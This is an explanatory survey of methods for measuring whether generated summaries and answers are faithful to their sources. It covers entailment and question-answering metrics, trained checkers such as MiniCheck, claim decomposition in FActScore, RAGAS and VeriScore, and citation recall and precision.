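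The benefit of splitting the text depends on the classifier. With one classifier, trained on a standard entailment dataset, comparing pairs of sentences instead of whole texts raised the simple version's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With another that was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, accuracy was 72.1% either way. Better training data could apparently fix much of the mismatch without splitting.

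### Questions and answers

An entailment score doesn't show which detail is wrong. Metrics based on question answering can, at least in principle. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built one called QAGS, which works in four steps:

1. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. A model writes questions about the summary that have those phrases as answers.
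3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The metric compares each pair of answers by the words they share, using F1, and averages the results over 20 questions.

In one example, the source is a report on a rugby league match between Leeds and Castleford. Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, and Ryan Hall was sent to the sin-bin for the first time in his career. The generated summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield and says Hall was "sent to Leeds Rhino".

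| Question | Answer from source | Answer from summary | Shared words (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Joel Moon | Kevin Sinfield | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | No answer | Ryan Hall | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

With these three questions alone, the score would be 0.33, and a reader could see which answers had failed to match.

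Counting shared words is a crude way to compare answers. "$12.6 million" and "$3.45 million" share one word out of two, so a badly wrong figure gets an F1 of 0.5. Correct answers can also score 0. When asked where the mummified birds in an article were found, the model answered "six separate catacombs" from the source and "ancient Egypt" from the summary, and both were right. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found such mismatches in 8% of them. More often, 32.5% of the time, the model gave a wrong answer from the source.

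FEQA, which Durmus and colleagues proposed in the same year, masks a phrase in the summary, generates a question that the phrase answers, and looks for the answer only in the source. In a hand check of 100 questions, about 94% were sound, and the answering model behaved correctly on 78%. The model made more mistakes on long articles.

*QuestEval* (Scialom and colleagues, 2021) added a second set of questions, written from the source, to test whether the summary covers the important points. A short summary can therefore lose marks even if the source supports everything in it. According to *QFS-Composer* (2026), an extra component weights these questions by their relevance to the source. Laban and colleagues switched this weighting off because it made QuestEval worse at detecting inconsistencies.

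Early studies disagreed about which family was better. On XSum, Durmus and colleagues found a Spearman correlation with human judgements of 0.21 for FEQA and about zero for an entailment classifier. Maynez and colleagues had found the reverse on the same dataset. The two groups used different classifiers and different question-answering models, so each result is better evidence about those models than about the two families.

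Later comparisons were closer. Falke and colleagues had released 373 source sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. People chose the correct one 84% of the time. QAGS scored it higher 72% of the time, FactCC 70%, and ESIM, the best of the original classifiers, 68%. On the six datasets from Laban and colleagues, QuestEval had a balanced accuracy of 69.4% and FEQA 58.7%, both below SummaC. Both were also more than ten times slower than SummaC. QuestEval processed about 23 documents a minute, and the trained version of SummaC processed 433.

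### Questions that repeat the error

The second question in the rugby example repeats the summary's mistaken claim that Hall was sent to Leeds Rhino, so the source has no answer to it. QAGS therefore counts "Ryan Hall" as wrong, although Hall was the player sent off.

In *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) give the example of a summary that correctly says someone collects matchbox labels but adds the invented detail "for the past 15 years". The question-answering metric then generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?"

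This question fails to identify the 15 years as invented, however the answering model responds. The model may overlook the 15 years and return "matchbox labels" from the source, in which case the two answers match and the question reveals no error. Or it may correctly find that the source has no answer, in which case the metric marks "matchbox labels" as the error, although the source supports that part.

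Kamoi and colleagues measured how QuestEval's treatment of supported phrases changed when its questions contained errors from the summary. On one set of XSum summaries, QuestEval passed 56% of supported phrases when the question contained no such error, but only 30.5% when it repeated an extrinsic error (an invented detail). On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the drop was much smaller, from 98.7% to 93.9%.

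A simple check that flagged any content word in the summary that did not appear in the source located errors better than QuestEval or QAFactEval, a later metric of the same kind. Having people write the questions did not solve the problem. A long question tends to repeat the summary's error, while a short one may be unclear.

These metrics are also poor at catching errors in verbs and negation, because they generate questions only about names and noun phrases. In the datasets that Kamoi and colleagues used, 25% to 29% of the wrong words lay outside such phrases. Suppose the source predicts snow for Atlanta and the summary reads "Snow wasn't predicted for Atlanta". The metric might generate the question "What wasn't predicted for Atlanta?" and extract the answer "snow" from both texts, so the summary would pass even though it contradicts the source.

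### Checkers trained for the task

AlignScore and MiniCheck, like Vectara's HHEM, are small models trained to check a text against a source. Zha and colleagues released AlignScore in 2023, having trained it on 4.7 million examples from existing datasets for tasks such as entailment, question answering and paraphrasing. It has 355 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which is far fewer than a modern language model has.

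Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, used far less data but designed it to address two weaknesses of earlier checkers, which were poor at combining evidence from several sentences and at testing every part of a claim. They illustrate both with a television discussion about flight delays. One speaker predicts that airlines will blame weather and labour problems as factors outside their control. Another accepts this about the weather but not about labour. A generated summary reports that airlines blame both "but experts disagree". The summary is right about labour but wrong about the weather, because the second speaker disputes only the labour excuse. A checker can find the error only by connecting the two speakers' remarks and testing the parts of the claim separately.

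To create training examples of this kind, they started with a claim and had a language model split it into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination. For example, the fact "Ana moved to Chile in 2010" might yield "Ana moved to Chile the year her son was born" and "Her son was born in 2010". GPT-4 then wrote a document that contained all of the sentences and so supported the claim. It also wrote versions with one sentence left out, most of which no longer supported the claim. A model trained on these near-identical documents has to learn to notice when a necessary fact is missing.

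A second method started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised a passage in one sentence, and the researchers deleted its sentences one at a time from the passage to see which facts lost their support. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples. For the largest version of MiniCheck, the researchers added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset.

Testing such checkers fairly requires varied data. TRUE, a collection from 2022, put 11 datasets from summarisation, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrasing into the same yes-or-no form. Tang and colleagues assembled LLM-AggreFact, which is closer to how people now use language models. Its ten datasets include summaries of news and meetings, answers from search engines, and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. Language models wrote nearly all of the claims, including any errors, and people labelled every claim. A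 checker's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the ten datasets, with the same threshold for all of them.

| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11 billion | 1.7 million | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| SummaC, simple version | 60 million | 371,000 | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
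| AlignScore with MiniCheck's data | 355 million | 14,000 more | 72.7% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 770 million | 35,000 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 75.3% | $107 |

Checking about 13,000 claims with MiniCheck cost less than a four-hundredth as much as with GPT-4, and MiniCheck scored within a point of GPT-4. The training data mattered more than the size of the model. T5-NLI-Mixed, an entailment model with 14 times as many parameters as MiniCheck, scored almost 14 points lower. Training on 14,000 well-chosen examples raised AlignScore's result by more than two points.

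Scores also vary widely between datasets. MiniCheck scored 86.2% on a dataset that tests reasoning about search queries, but 59.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by specialists. GPT-4 scored about the same on ExpertQA, at 59.2%.

The trained version of SummaC had beaten the simple version on news summaries, but it scored lower here, at 62.1%. The fixed threshold may be part of the reason, since Laban and colleagues had tuned theirs for each dataset. Anyone who adopts a checker faces this problem, because a threshold that works on one kind of document may fail on another.

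These results are from 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results don't show that a small checker can match today's best models. MiniCheck also gives a verdict on a claim without identifying the faulty part, and it assumes that one document is enough to support each claim.

### When is a small checker enough?

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested checkers that run on an ordinary laptop. They used HaluEval, a dataset that pairs faithful answers, dialogue replies and summaries with plausible but wrong ones written by ChatGPT. Their main checker was an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters, which they also combined with a measure of how similar the text and source were in meaning.

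One measure of a checker's performance is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a higher hallucination score to a randomly chosen hallucinated text than to a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect checker gives 1.

| Task | Entailment alone | Entailment and similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.795 | 0.873 |
| Dialogue | 0.713 | 0.749 |
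| Summarisation | 0.567 | 0.574 |

The second column probably overstates how well the method works. In HaluEval, the hallucinated answers resemble the source more than the faithful ones do, because ChatGPT wrote them to sound plausible. Faujdar and Kadvani therefore counted greater similarity as a sign of hallucination. In ordinary use, an answer that closely follows its source is more likely to be faithful, so the same rule could make a checker worse.

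The entailment classifier alone was fairly useful for question answering, where both source and answer are short. It caught 62.5% of the hallucinated answers, and 86.5% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. But about half of the answers in the test were hallucinated, far more than most systems produce. These figures imply that the classifier wrongly flags roughly one faithful answer in ten. At the same error rates, if 50 of every 1,000 answers were hallucinated, it would catch about 31 of them and wrongly flag about 95 faithful answers.

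That may be good enough for a first filter that sends doubtful answers to a person or a larger model, but more than a third of the hallucinations get through, which is too many to certify an answer as faithful.

Many of the errors the classifier missed were fluent and on topic. It passed "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama", a false statement about a chain of department stores, but flagged correct answers as short as "two". In dialogue, it missed replies that named the wrong film director, and in summaries, it missed single altered facts. Faujdar and Kadvani did not score numbers and negations separately, but changing a number or a negation is a similarly small edit.

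The classifier did poorly on summarisation largely because the sources were long. It read only the first 800 characters of each document, while the typical document had about 3,500, so it missed most of the evidence. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised the AUC from 0.567 to 0.629. Doubling it again lowered the AUC to 0.577, because most of the inputs were then longer than the classifier was designed to handle.

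Cutting the whole document into pieces of 800 characters and combining the scores as SummaC does worked better. This raised the AUC to 0.683, the best result for summarisation, but took about twenty times as many calculations. The laptop could check about four texts a second in a single pass, so it would need roughly five seconds for each summary. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average made a single unsupported sentence count for more, but gave an AUC of only 0.633.

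### Checking one claim at a time

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) addresses both long sources and diluted errors. Its system, HallDetect, uses a small language model to break a response into single claims, which an entailment classifier then checks. The whole system runs on one consumer graphics card.

HallDetect divides the source in five ways, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages. The longer passages can bring together evidence from separate sentences, while the shorter ones make a local contradiction easier to detect. The classifier compares each claim with every passage, and the claim's score is

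claim score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different passages. If one passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.90 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.70, the score is 0.20. A claim the source never mentions gets a score near zero, because no passage supports or contradicts it.

The system then combines the n claim scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the nth root, so low scores count for more than in an ordinary average. If three claims score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.63, but their geometric mean is 0.43. HallDetect subtracts the geometric mean from 1 and flags the response if the result is above 0.5, so it would flag this one at 0.57. It also flags any response in which a single claim scores zero or less.

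This design catches most hallucinations but raises many false alarms. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries that Wang and colleagues had annotated, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the hallucinated summaries, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated. When the same classifier compared the whole article with the whole summary, 83% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated, but it caught only 52% of the hallucinated summaries. HallDetect had the higher F1, 0.73 to 0.77 compared with 0.64.

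It did much worse on summaries of dialogue, where more than three quarters of its alarms were false. On biomedical questions, a simple comparison of meaning between source and response had an F1 of 0.60. HallDetect ranged from 0.46 to 0.67 depending on the language model that extracted the claims, and beat the simple comparison only with some of them. Extraction also causes errors. A claim that begins with "he" may no longer show who "he" is, and the classifier may then find a contradiction where there is none.

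HallDetect extracts claims and divides the source, while the whole-text comparison does neither, so the gain could come from either step. Oukelmoun and colleagues have not yet compared HallDetect with MiniCheck, which checks whole sentences and needs no language model to prepare them.

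## What changes when a text is split into claims and a language model checks each one?

HallDetect splits a response into claims before checking it. Most such methods follow a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed in *FActScore* to measure how often language models get facts about the world right. They asked three systems for short biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" that each convey one piece of information, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported.

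FActScore splits a text into individual facts because a single sentence often mixes right and wrong. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported facts. If each biography were judged only as entirely right or wrong, one with two thirds of its facts right would get the same zero as one with only a tenth right. The share of supported facts was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searched the web before writing. All three systems are long out of date, but the procedure is still in use.

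Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *RAGAS*, applied the same idea to supplied documents. Their measure compares an answer with the passages that a RAG system retrieved:

faithfulness = claims that the passages support / all claims in the answer

A true claim that is missing from the passages lowers this score, whereas it would raise a FActScore if Wikipedia happened to contain it.

### The procedure step by step

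The full procedure has five steps, although some methods merge or skip a few of them.

1. A language model splits the response into short claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the response, for example by replacing "it" with a name.
3. A search finds the parts of the source that bear on each claim. If the source is short, the judge can read all of it.
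4. The judge decides whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. A formula combines the verdicts into a score.

Suppose a source reads: "The Elm Street library reopened on 3 May after repairs to its roof. It opens at 9 am on weekdays and is closed on Sundays. Members may borrow up to eight books." A model answers a question about the library with: "The Elm Street library reopened in May after roof repairs. It opens at 9 am on weekdays and is closed on Sundays. Members can borrow up to ten books."

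| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|
| The Elm Street library reopened in May. | Yes |
| The Elm Street library had roof repairs before it reopened. | Yes |
| The Elm Street library opens at 9 am on weekdays. | Yes |
| The Elm Street library is closed on Sundays. | Yes |
| Members of the Elm Street library can borrow up to ten books. | No |

The source supports four of the five claims, so the faithfulness score is 0.8. The same answer fails the all-or-nothing test that Jacovi and colleagues use, because one claim is unsupported.

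RAGAS splits and checks an answer with only two prompts. With the first, a model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. With the second, it receives the retrieved passages and the whole list of statements, and gives a short explanation and a yes or no for each. FActScore has to search Wikipedia for every fact, and this step greatly affects accuracy. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge the facts in its own biographies without any passages, it estimated that 90.1% were supported, while people had found 58.3%. With passages, its estimate was 65.1%.

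Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. RAGAS matched their choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT simply scored each answer from 0 to 10. This was an easy test because ChatGPT wrote one answer in each pair without the source, so the result gives little evidence of how well RAGAS detects one wrong number in an otherwise faithful answer.

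### From claims to whole responses

The share of responses that are fully supported can be much lower than the share of claims that are supported. If the source supports each claim with probability p, and errors occur independently, it supports all n claims in a response with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.98 and 20 claims, this is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one response in three would contain at least one unsupported claim.

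| Claims the source supports | 5-claim answers with no error | 20-claim answers with no error | 40-claim answers with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 13% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 67% |

Forty claims is a realistic number for one text. The biographies in the study by Min and colleagues averaged between 26 and 41 facts, although most were only about 110 to 155 words long.

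Errors in generated text are not independent. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, and suggested that one mistake leads to others. Their annotators also found facts that were irrelevant because they depended on an earlier, unsupported one. Errors cluster by subject too. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people most often mentioned in training data to 16% for the most obscure. In a RAG system, misreading a single passage could make several claims wrong.

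When errors cluster, more answers are free of them than the formula predicts. If 100 answers contain 20 claims each and 40 of the 2,000 claims are unsupported, the claim-level rate is again 98%. In that case, 98% of the answers are fully supported if all 40 errors fall in two answers, but only 60% are if each error falls in a different answer. Evaluators therefore have to measure the response-level rate directly, because they can't calculate it from the claim-level rate.

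### How the split changes the score

The denominator of a claim-level score depends on how finely the text is divided. In an example from *Faithfulness*, part of the Ragas software's documentation, the source says that Einstein was German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. The answer is "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879." Ragas splits this answer into two claims, but coarser and finer splits are just as accurate.

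| Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Einstein was born in Germany. Einstein was born on 20 March 1879. | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Einstein was born in Germany. He was born in 1879. He was born in March. He was born on the 20th of the month. | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The sentence contains the same mistake each time. An all-or-nothing test would fail it under all three splits.

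Splitting a text into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim for each state, though one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". People and models often produce different numbers of claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared splits by human annotators and by ChatGPT, and the number of claims differed for 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of them and fewer in 18.

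In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the splitting method affects the FActScore. They applied seven splitting set-ups to the same 6,000 biographies, 500 from each of 12 models. The table leaves out one set-up that used FActScore's prompt with fewer examples and gave almost the same result as the original.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | FActScore |
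|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Prompt that asks for as many claims as possible | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| Grammatical parser, with a model to tidy its output | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt with examples based on Bertrand Russell's logic | 43.5 | 33.0% |

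Most of the spread comes from the parser, which produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". About 14% of its claims did not follow from the sentence they came from. ChatGPT scored higher than GPT-4 with the parser (36.8% to 35.6%), but lower with FActScore's own prompt (52.2% to 55.9%).

The coarsest and finest of the prompted methods gave the same average score. A finer split produces more supported and more unsupported claims, so the score rises only if the correct parts of a text break into more pieces than the incorrect ones. Scores for single models varied more than the averages. Alpaca 13B, for example, scored from 35.1% to 41.1% depending on the prompt. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little if different researchers split the texts differently.

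Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that claims the splitter invented don't count against the model being tested. This raised the scores, but the prompted methods still differed by about as much as before, ranging from 35.6% to 38.0%. They also propose DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support, to measure a splitter's quality. The Russell-inspired prompt scored highest, at 42.3. However, splitters can score higher by producing more claims, which does not always make the split better.

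When a text is split into claims that overlap, one mistake can be counted several times. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes how SAFE, a method that extends FActScore, split a remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If a source described the house as a hotel, the mistake of calling it a museum would count three times.

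Errors in splitting may now be a smaller problem. Researchers checked 120 randomly chosen splits by hand for *VetScore* (2026), a measure for answers to veterinary questions, and found faults in 11. Most of the faulty splits changed the meaning slightly, divided a passage too little or left a pronoun unresolved. Correcting them changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or by 0.006 when averaged over all 120. The check could not settle how finely to split a text, because the same sentence can be split correctly in several ways.

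FActScore also gives every claim the same weight. In the library answer, the wrong borrowing limit counts as much as the month of reopening would, although a reader may care about only one. *VetScore* instead weights claims by risk, which requires someone to decide how serious each kind of error is.

### Does splitting make the verdicts more accurate?

A short claim ought to be easier to judge than a long text, but splitting also creates new chances for error. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined whether the gain outweighs the added errors. They compared judging a whole text with judging its claims separately, using three splitting methods, three judges and four datasets. For each split text, they ran a separate search for each claim and combined the judge's scores with a harmonic mean. The table gives balanced accuracy for two of the datasets.

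| Text and judge | Whole text | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Single Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT responses, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT responses, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting tended to help when the judge was weak or the text was long. On single Wikipedia claims, two of the three splitting methods made AlignScore slightly better, but all three made the stronger MiniCheck worse. FActScore's very fine splitting worsened the stronger judges' results more than the other methods did.

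Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple formula:

change in accuracy = A(short) × (1 − E) − A(long) × (1 − e)

A(short) and A(long) are the judge's accuracy on short claims and on the whole text. E is the combined error from splitting the text and searching many times, and e is the error from searching once. Suppose E is 0.10 and e is 0.05. A judge that is 90% accurate on short claims and 80% accurate on long texts gains 5 points from splitting, because 0.81 − 0.76 = 0.05. If its accuracy on long texts were 88% instead, it would lose almost 3 points.

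In one test, between one and nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers were joined, and GPT-4o split each resulting text into a fixed number of claims. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Repeated searches cause part of the loss, which mostly disappears when the user supplies a short document. *MiniCheck* tested a situation closer to this one, with each claim paired with its document. Splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Tang and colleagues advised against splitting unless it clearly improved accuracy.

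More recent work has not found a consistent benefit either. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part of a claim came with its own evidence. F1 changed very little on that dataset when the evidence for the whole claim was repeated for each part, and splitting without matched evidence lowered F1 by 0.07 on another dataset. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some questions drew the model's attention to side issues.

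When a claim is checked whole, strong evidence for two of its parts can outweigh evidence against a third, and the claim may pass. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this failure and avoids it by checking the parts separately and rejecting the whole claim if the evidence refutes any of them. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern in claims that the splitter had failed to divide.

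Splitting a text into claims is most likely to improve accuracy with long answers, weaker judges and evidence matched to each claim. With a single sentence and a strong judge, it mainly adds computation.

### What a claim loses when it leaves its context

A claim can change meaning when a splitter removes it from the surrounding text. The table shows four ways this can happen, each with a made-up example.

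| What is lost | Sentence in the answer | Claim after splitting | Relevant part of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a pronoun refers to | "Ruiz hired Chen, and she later ran the lab." | She later ran the lab. | "Ruiz ran the lab after 2010. Chen never did." |
| A hedge | "The repairs may have caused the leak." | The repairs caused the leak. | "The repairs may have caused the leak." |
| A condition | "Members can borrow films if they pay a deposit." | Members can borrow films. | "Members can borrow films free of charge." |
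| Who said it | "The mayor said the library would close." | The library will close. | "The mayor said the library would close." |

The losses can lower or raise the score. In the second and fourth rows, the answer is faithful, but a careful judge would reject the claim because it is more definite than the source. In the third row, the answer invents a deposit, yet the shortened claim passes. In the first row, "she" most naturally refers to Chen, so the answer is wrong, but a judge that takes "she" to mean Ruiz would pass the claim.

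Splitting can also remove the links between claims. "The library closed because the roof leaked" might become "The library closed" and "The roof leaked". A source may support both claims without supporting the causal link, so a text can mislead even when each of its claims passes. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence about how the impeachment of Andrew Johnson set a precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct. This sentence can't be split at all, because its point depends on how the parts relate.

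FActScore's original prompt did not resolve pronouns. For example, it extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. SAFE added a second step to rewrite such claims and a third to discard irrelevant ones. Song and colleagues found that these two steps took 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4 when run one at a time, and sometimes removed claims worth checking.

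Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts and rewrites claims in a single step. The model processes one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it and one after as context. It extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it, and ignores advice, opinion and fiction. Three people compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. They were asked to pick the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, so the result doesn't show that its final scores are more accurate.

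Ignoring unverifiable content makes sense when checking whether a text is true, but it is riskier when checking whether the text is faithful to a source. If a summary calls a company's results "disappointing" and the source does not, the word is unsupported, but a method that skips opinions would not check it. In one example from Hu and colleagues, VeriScore also dropped a statement about what a Russian fighter aircraft's success would depend on.

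VeriScore also penalises answers that say very little. Its score is the F1 of precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports, and a kind of recall, R:

R = the smaller of S / K and 1

S is the number of supported claims, and K is the median number of claims in all the models' answers to similar questions. If K were 8, the library answer would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 4/8 = 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62. Recall depends on which other models are in the comparison, and it counts claims regardless of their importance.

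Researchers still use VeriScore with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) offers a faster replacement.

Claimify, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft Research, is more cautious about ambiguity. It works in three stages:

1. It selects sentences with verifiable content and removes the parts that nobody could verify.
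2. It looks for ambiguity and asks whether readers would agree on one meaning, given the question and the surrounding text. If they would not, it sets the whole sentence aside.
3. It splits what remains into claims, with any added context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The brackets show a reviewer which words the model inferred. The second stage can also catch ambiguity about who said what. For example, if a sentence reports that John stressed how executives had supported him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship", the remark about mentorship may be John's or the writer's.

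Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and found that the original sentence, read in context, entailed 99% of the claims Claimify extracted. A prompted model judged entailment, and it had disagreed with the researchers on 5 of 80 claims in a trial, so the 99% figure is uncertain by a few percentage points. Claimify extracts no claims from the sentences it sets aside, so a score based on the rest doesn't cover them.

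They also propose a test of whether a claim has enough context. The test adds as much context as possible to the claim, checks both versions, and treats the missing context as a problem if the verdicts differ. For example, a splitter might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about his views in a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim reads well on its own, but a search might return evidence that he opposes regulation in healthcare, leading the judge to reject the claim. By this standard, "the court" needs no explanation in a claim about the decision to halt the 2000 Florida recount, because it can refer to only one court.

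Adding context makes claims longer, which undoes some of the splitting. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests keeping the facts small and showing the judge the complete claim while it checks each fact. Rewriting can also hide an error if the model corrects it while rephrasing the sentence. Oukelmoun and colleagues therefore instruct HallDetect's splitter to copy the response's own words.

### Claims, spans or whole responses

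A judge can also assess a whole response at once, or mark the unsupported words as Maynez and colleagues' annotators did. The library answer shows what a user learns from each method.

| Unit | What the judge has to read | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | The source and the response, once | "Unfaithful" |
| Marked span | The source and the response, once | "Members can borrow up to **ten** books." |
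| Claim | The source or selected passages, once per claim or once per batch | Four claims pass, and the claim about ten books fails |

Checking a whole response at once is the simplest option, and it works well for deciding whether to publish the response. If it fails the check, the user has to find the error unless the judge explains its verdict.

Marked spans show the user which words are wrong. They work well for a number or a name, but less well when the error is in how correct words are combined. In "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an annotator could mark "Former", "Former London mayor" or the whole phrase, and a score based on the number of marked words would differ with each choice.

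Splitting a text into claims gives a user a list to work through, and a system can attach the relevant passage to each verdict. The amount of computation depends on how the judge works. A judge that reads a 3,000-word source separately for each of 20 claims processes 60,000 words. RAGAS avoids this by sending all the claims in one prompt, and the Ragas library can also use Vectara's small HHEM model to do the checking. HallDetect needs a language model only to extract the claims, but it then makes up to 620 quick comparisons to check 20 claims against 31 passages. Human checking is much more expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have one biography checked, even though a model had already drafted the list of facts.

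A claim-based system can also fail a whole response if any of its claims is unsupported, but then one mistake by the judge is enough to fail a faithful response, and the risk grows with the number of claims. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, independently, it would fail about a third of faithful 20-claim answers.

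## How is grounding measured when a system finds and cites its own documents?

A RAG system retrieves its own sources. The search may miss the evidence, the model may ignore or misstate what the search found, or the retrieved page may be wrong.

Evaluators use separate measures for the search and the answer. To check the search, they can test whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question and complete enough to answer it. For the answer, faithfulness measures whether the model kept to the retrieved text, and correctness measures whether the answer agrees with one already known to be right.

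These measures can give different results. Suppose the Elm Street library has just raised its borrowing limit from eight books to twelve, and someone asks a RAG system what the limit is.

| What the search returns | Answer | Enough to answer from? | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current rules | Twelve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The current rules | Ten | Yes | No | No |
| Only the opening hours | Twelve | No | No | Yes |
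| Last year's rules | Eight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last year's rules | Twelve | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last two rows, the wrong answer gets a higher faithfulness score than the right one. Only the correctness check reveals the problem. Testing the retrieved text doesn't, because last year's rules are on topic and do give a limit. The correctness check needs a known answer, which evaluators have for benchmark questions but rarely for real users' questions.

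### Citation recall and precision

Many RAG systems cite a page after each sentence so that readers can check it. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well such citations work:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

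"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" treats each sentence as one statement. Every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Remarks the system makes about itself and questions to the user are exempt. Recall is the share of statements needing a source that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Precision is needed because a system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence.

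The table shows an answer with three statements and four citations.

| Statement | Cited pages | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| A. The library reopened in May after roof repairs. | 1 and 2 | Page 1 gives the month, and page 2 describes the repairs. |
| B. It is closed on Sundays. | 3 and 4 | Page 3 gives the opening hours, and page 4 is about another library. |
| C. Members can borrow up to twelve books. | None | |

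Citation recall is 2/3, because the citations support A and B in full but C has no citation. C is true, but the reader has nothing to check it against. Citation precision is 3/4, because only page 4 is irrelevant.

Pages 1 and 2 each support only part of statement A. Liu and colleagues count a citation that gives only partial support if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Without this rule, a system would lose marks for combining information from several pages.

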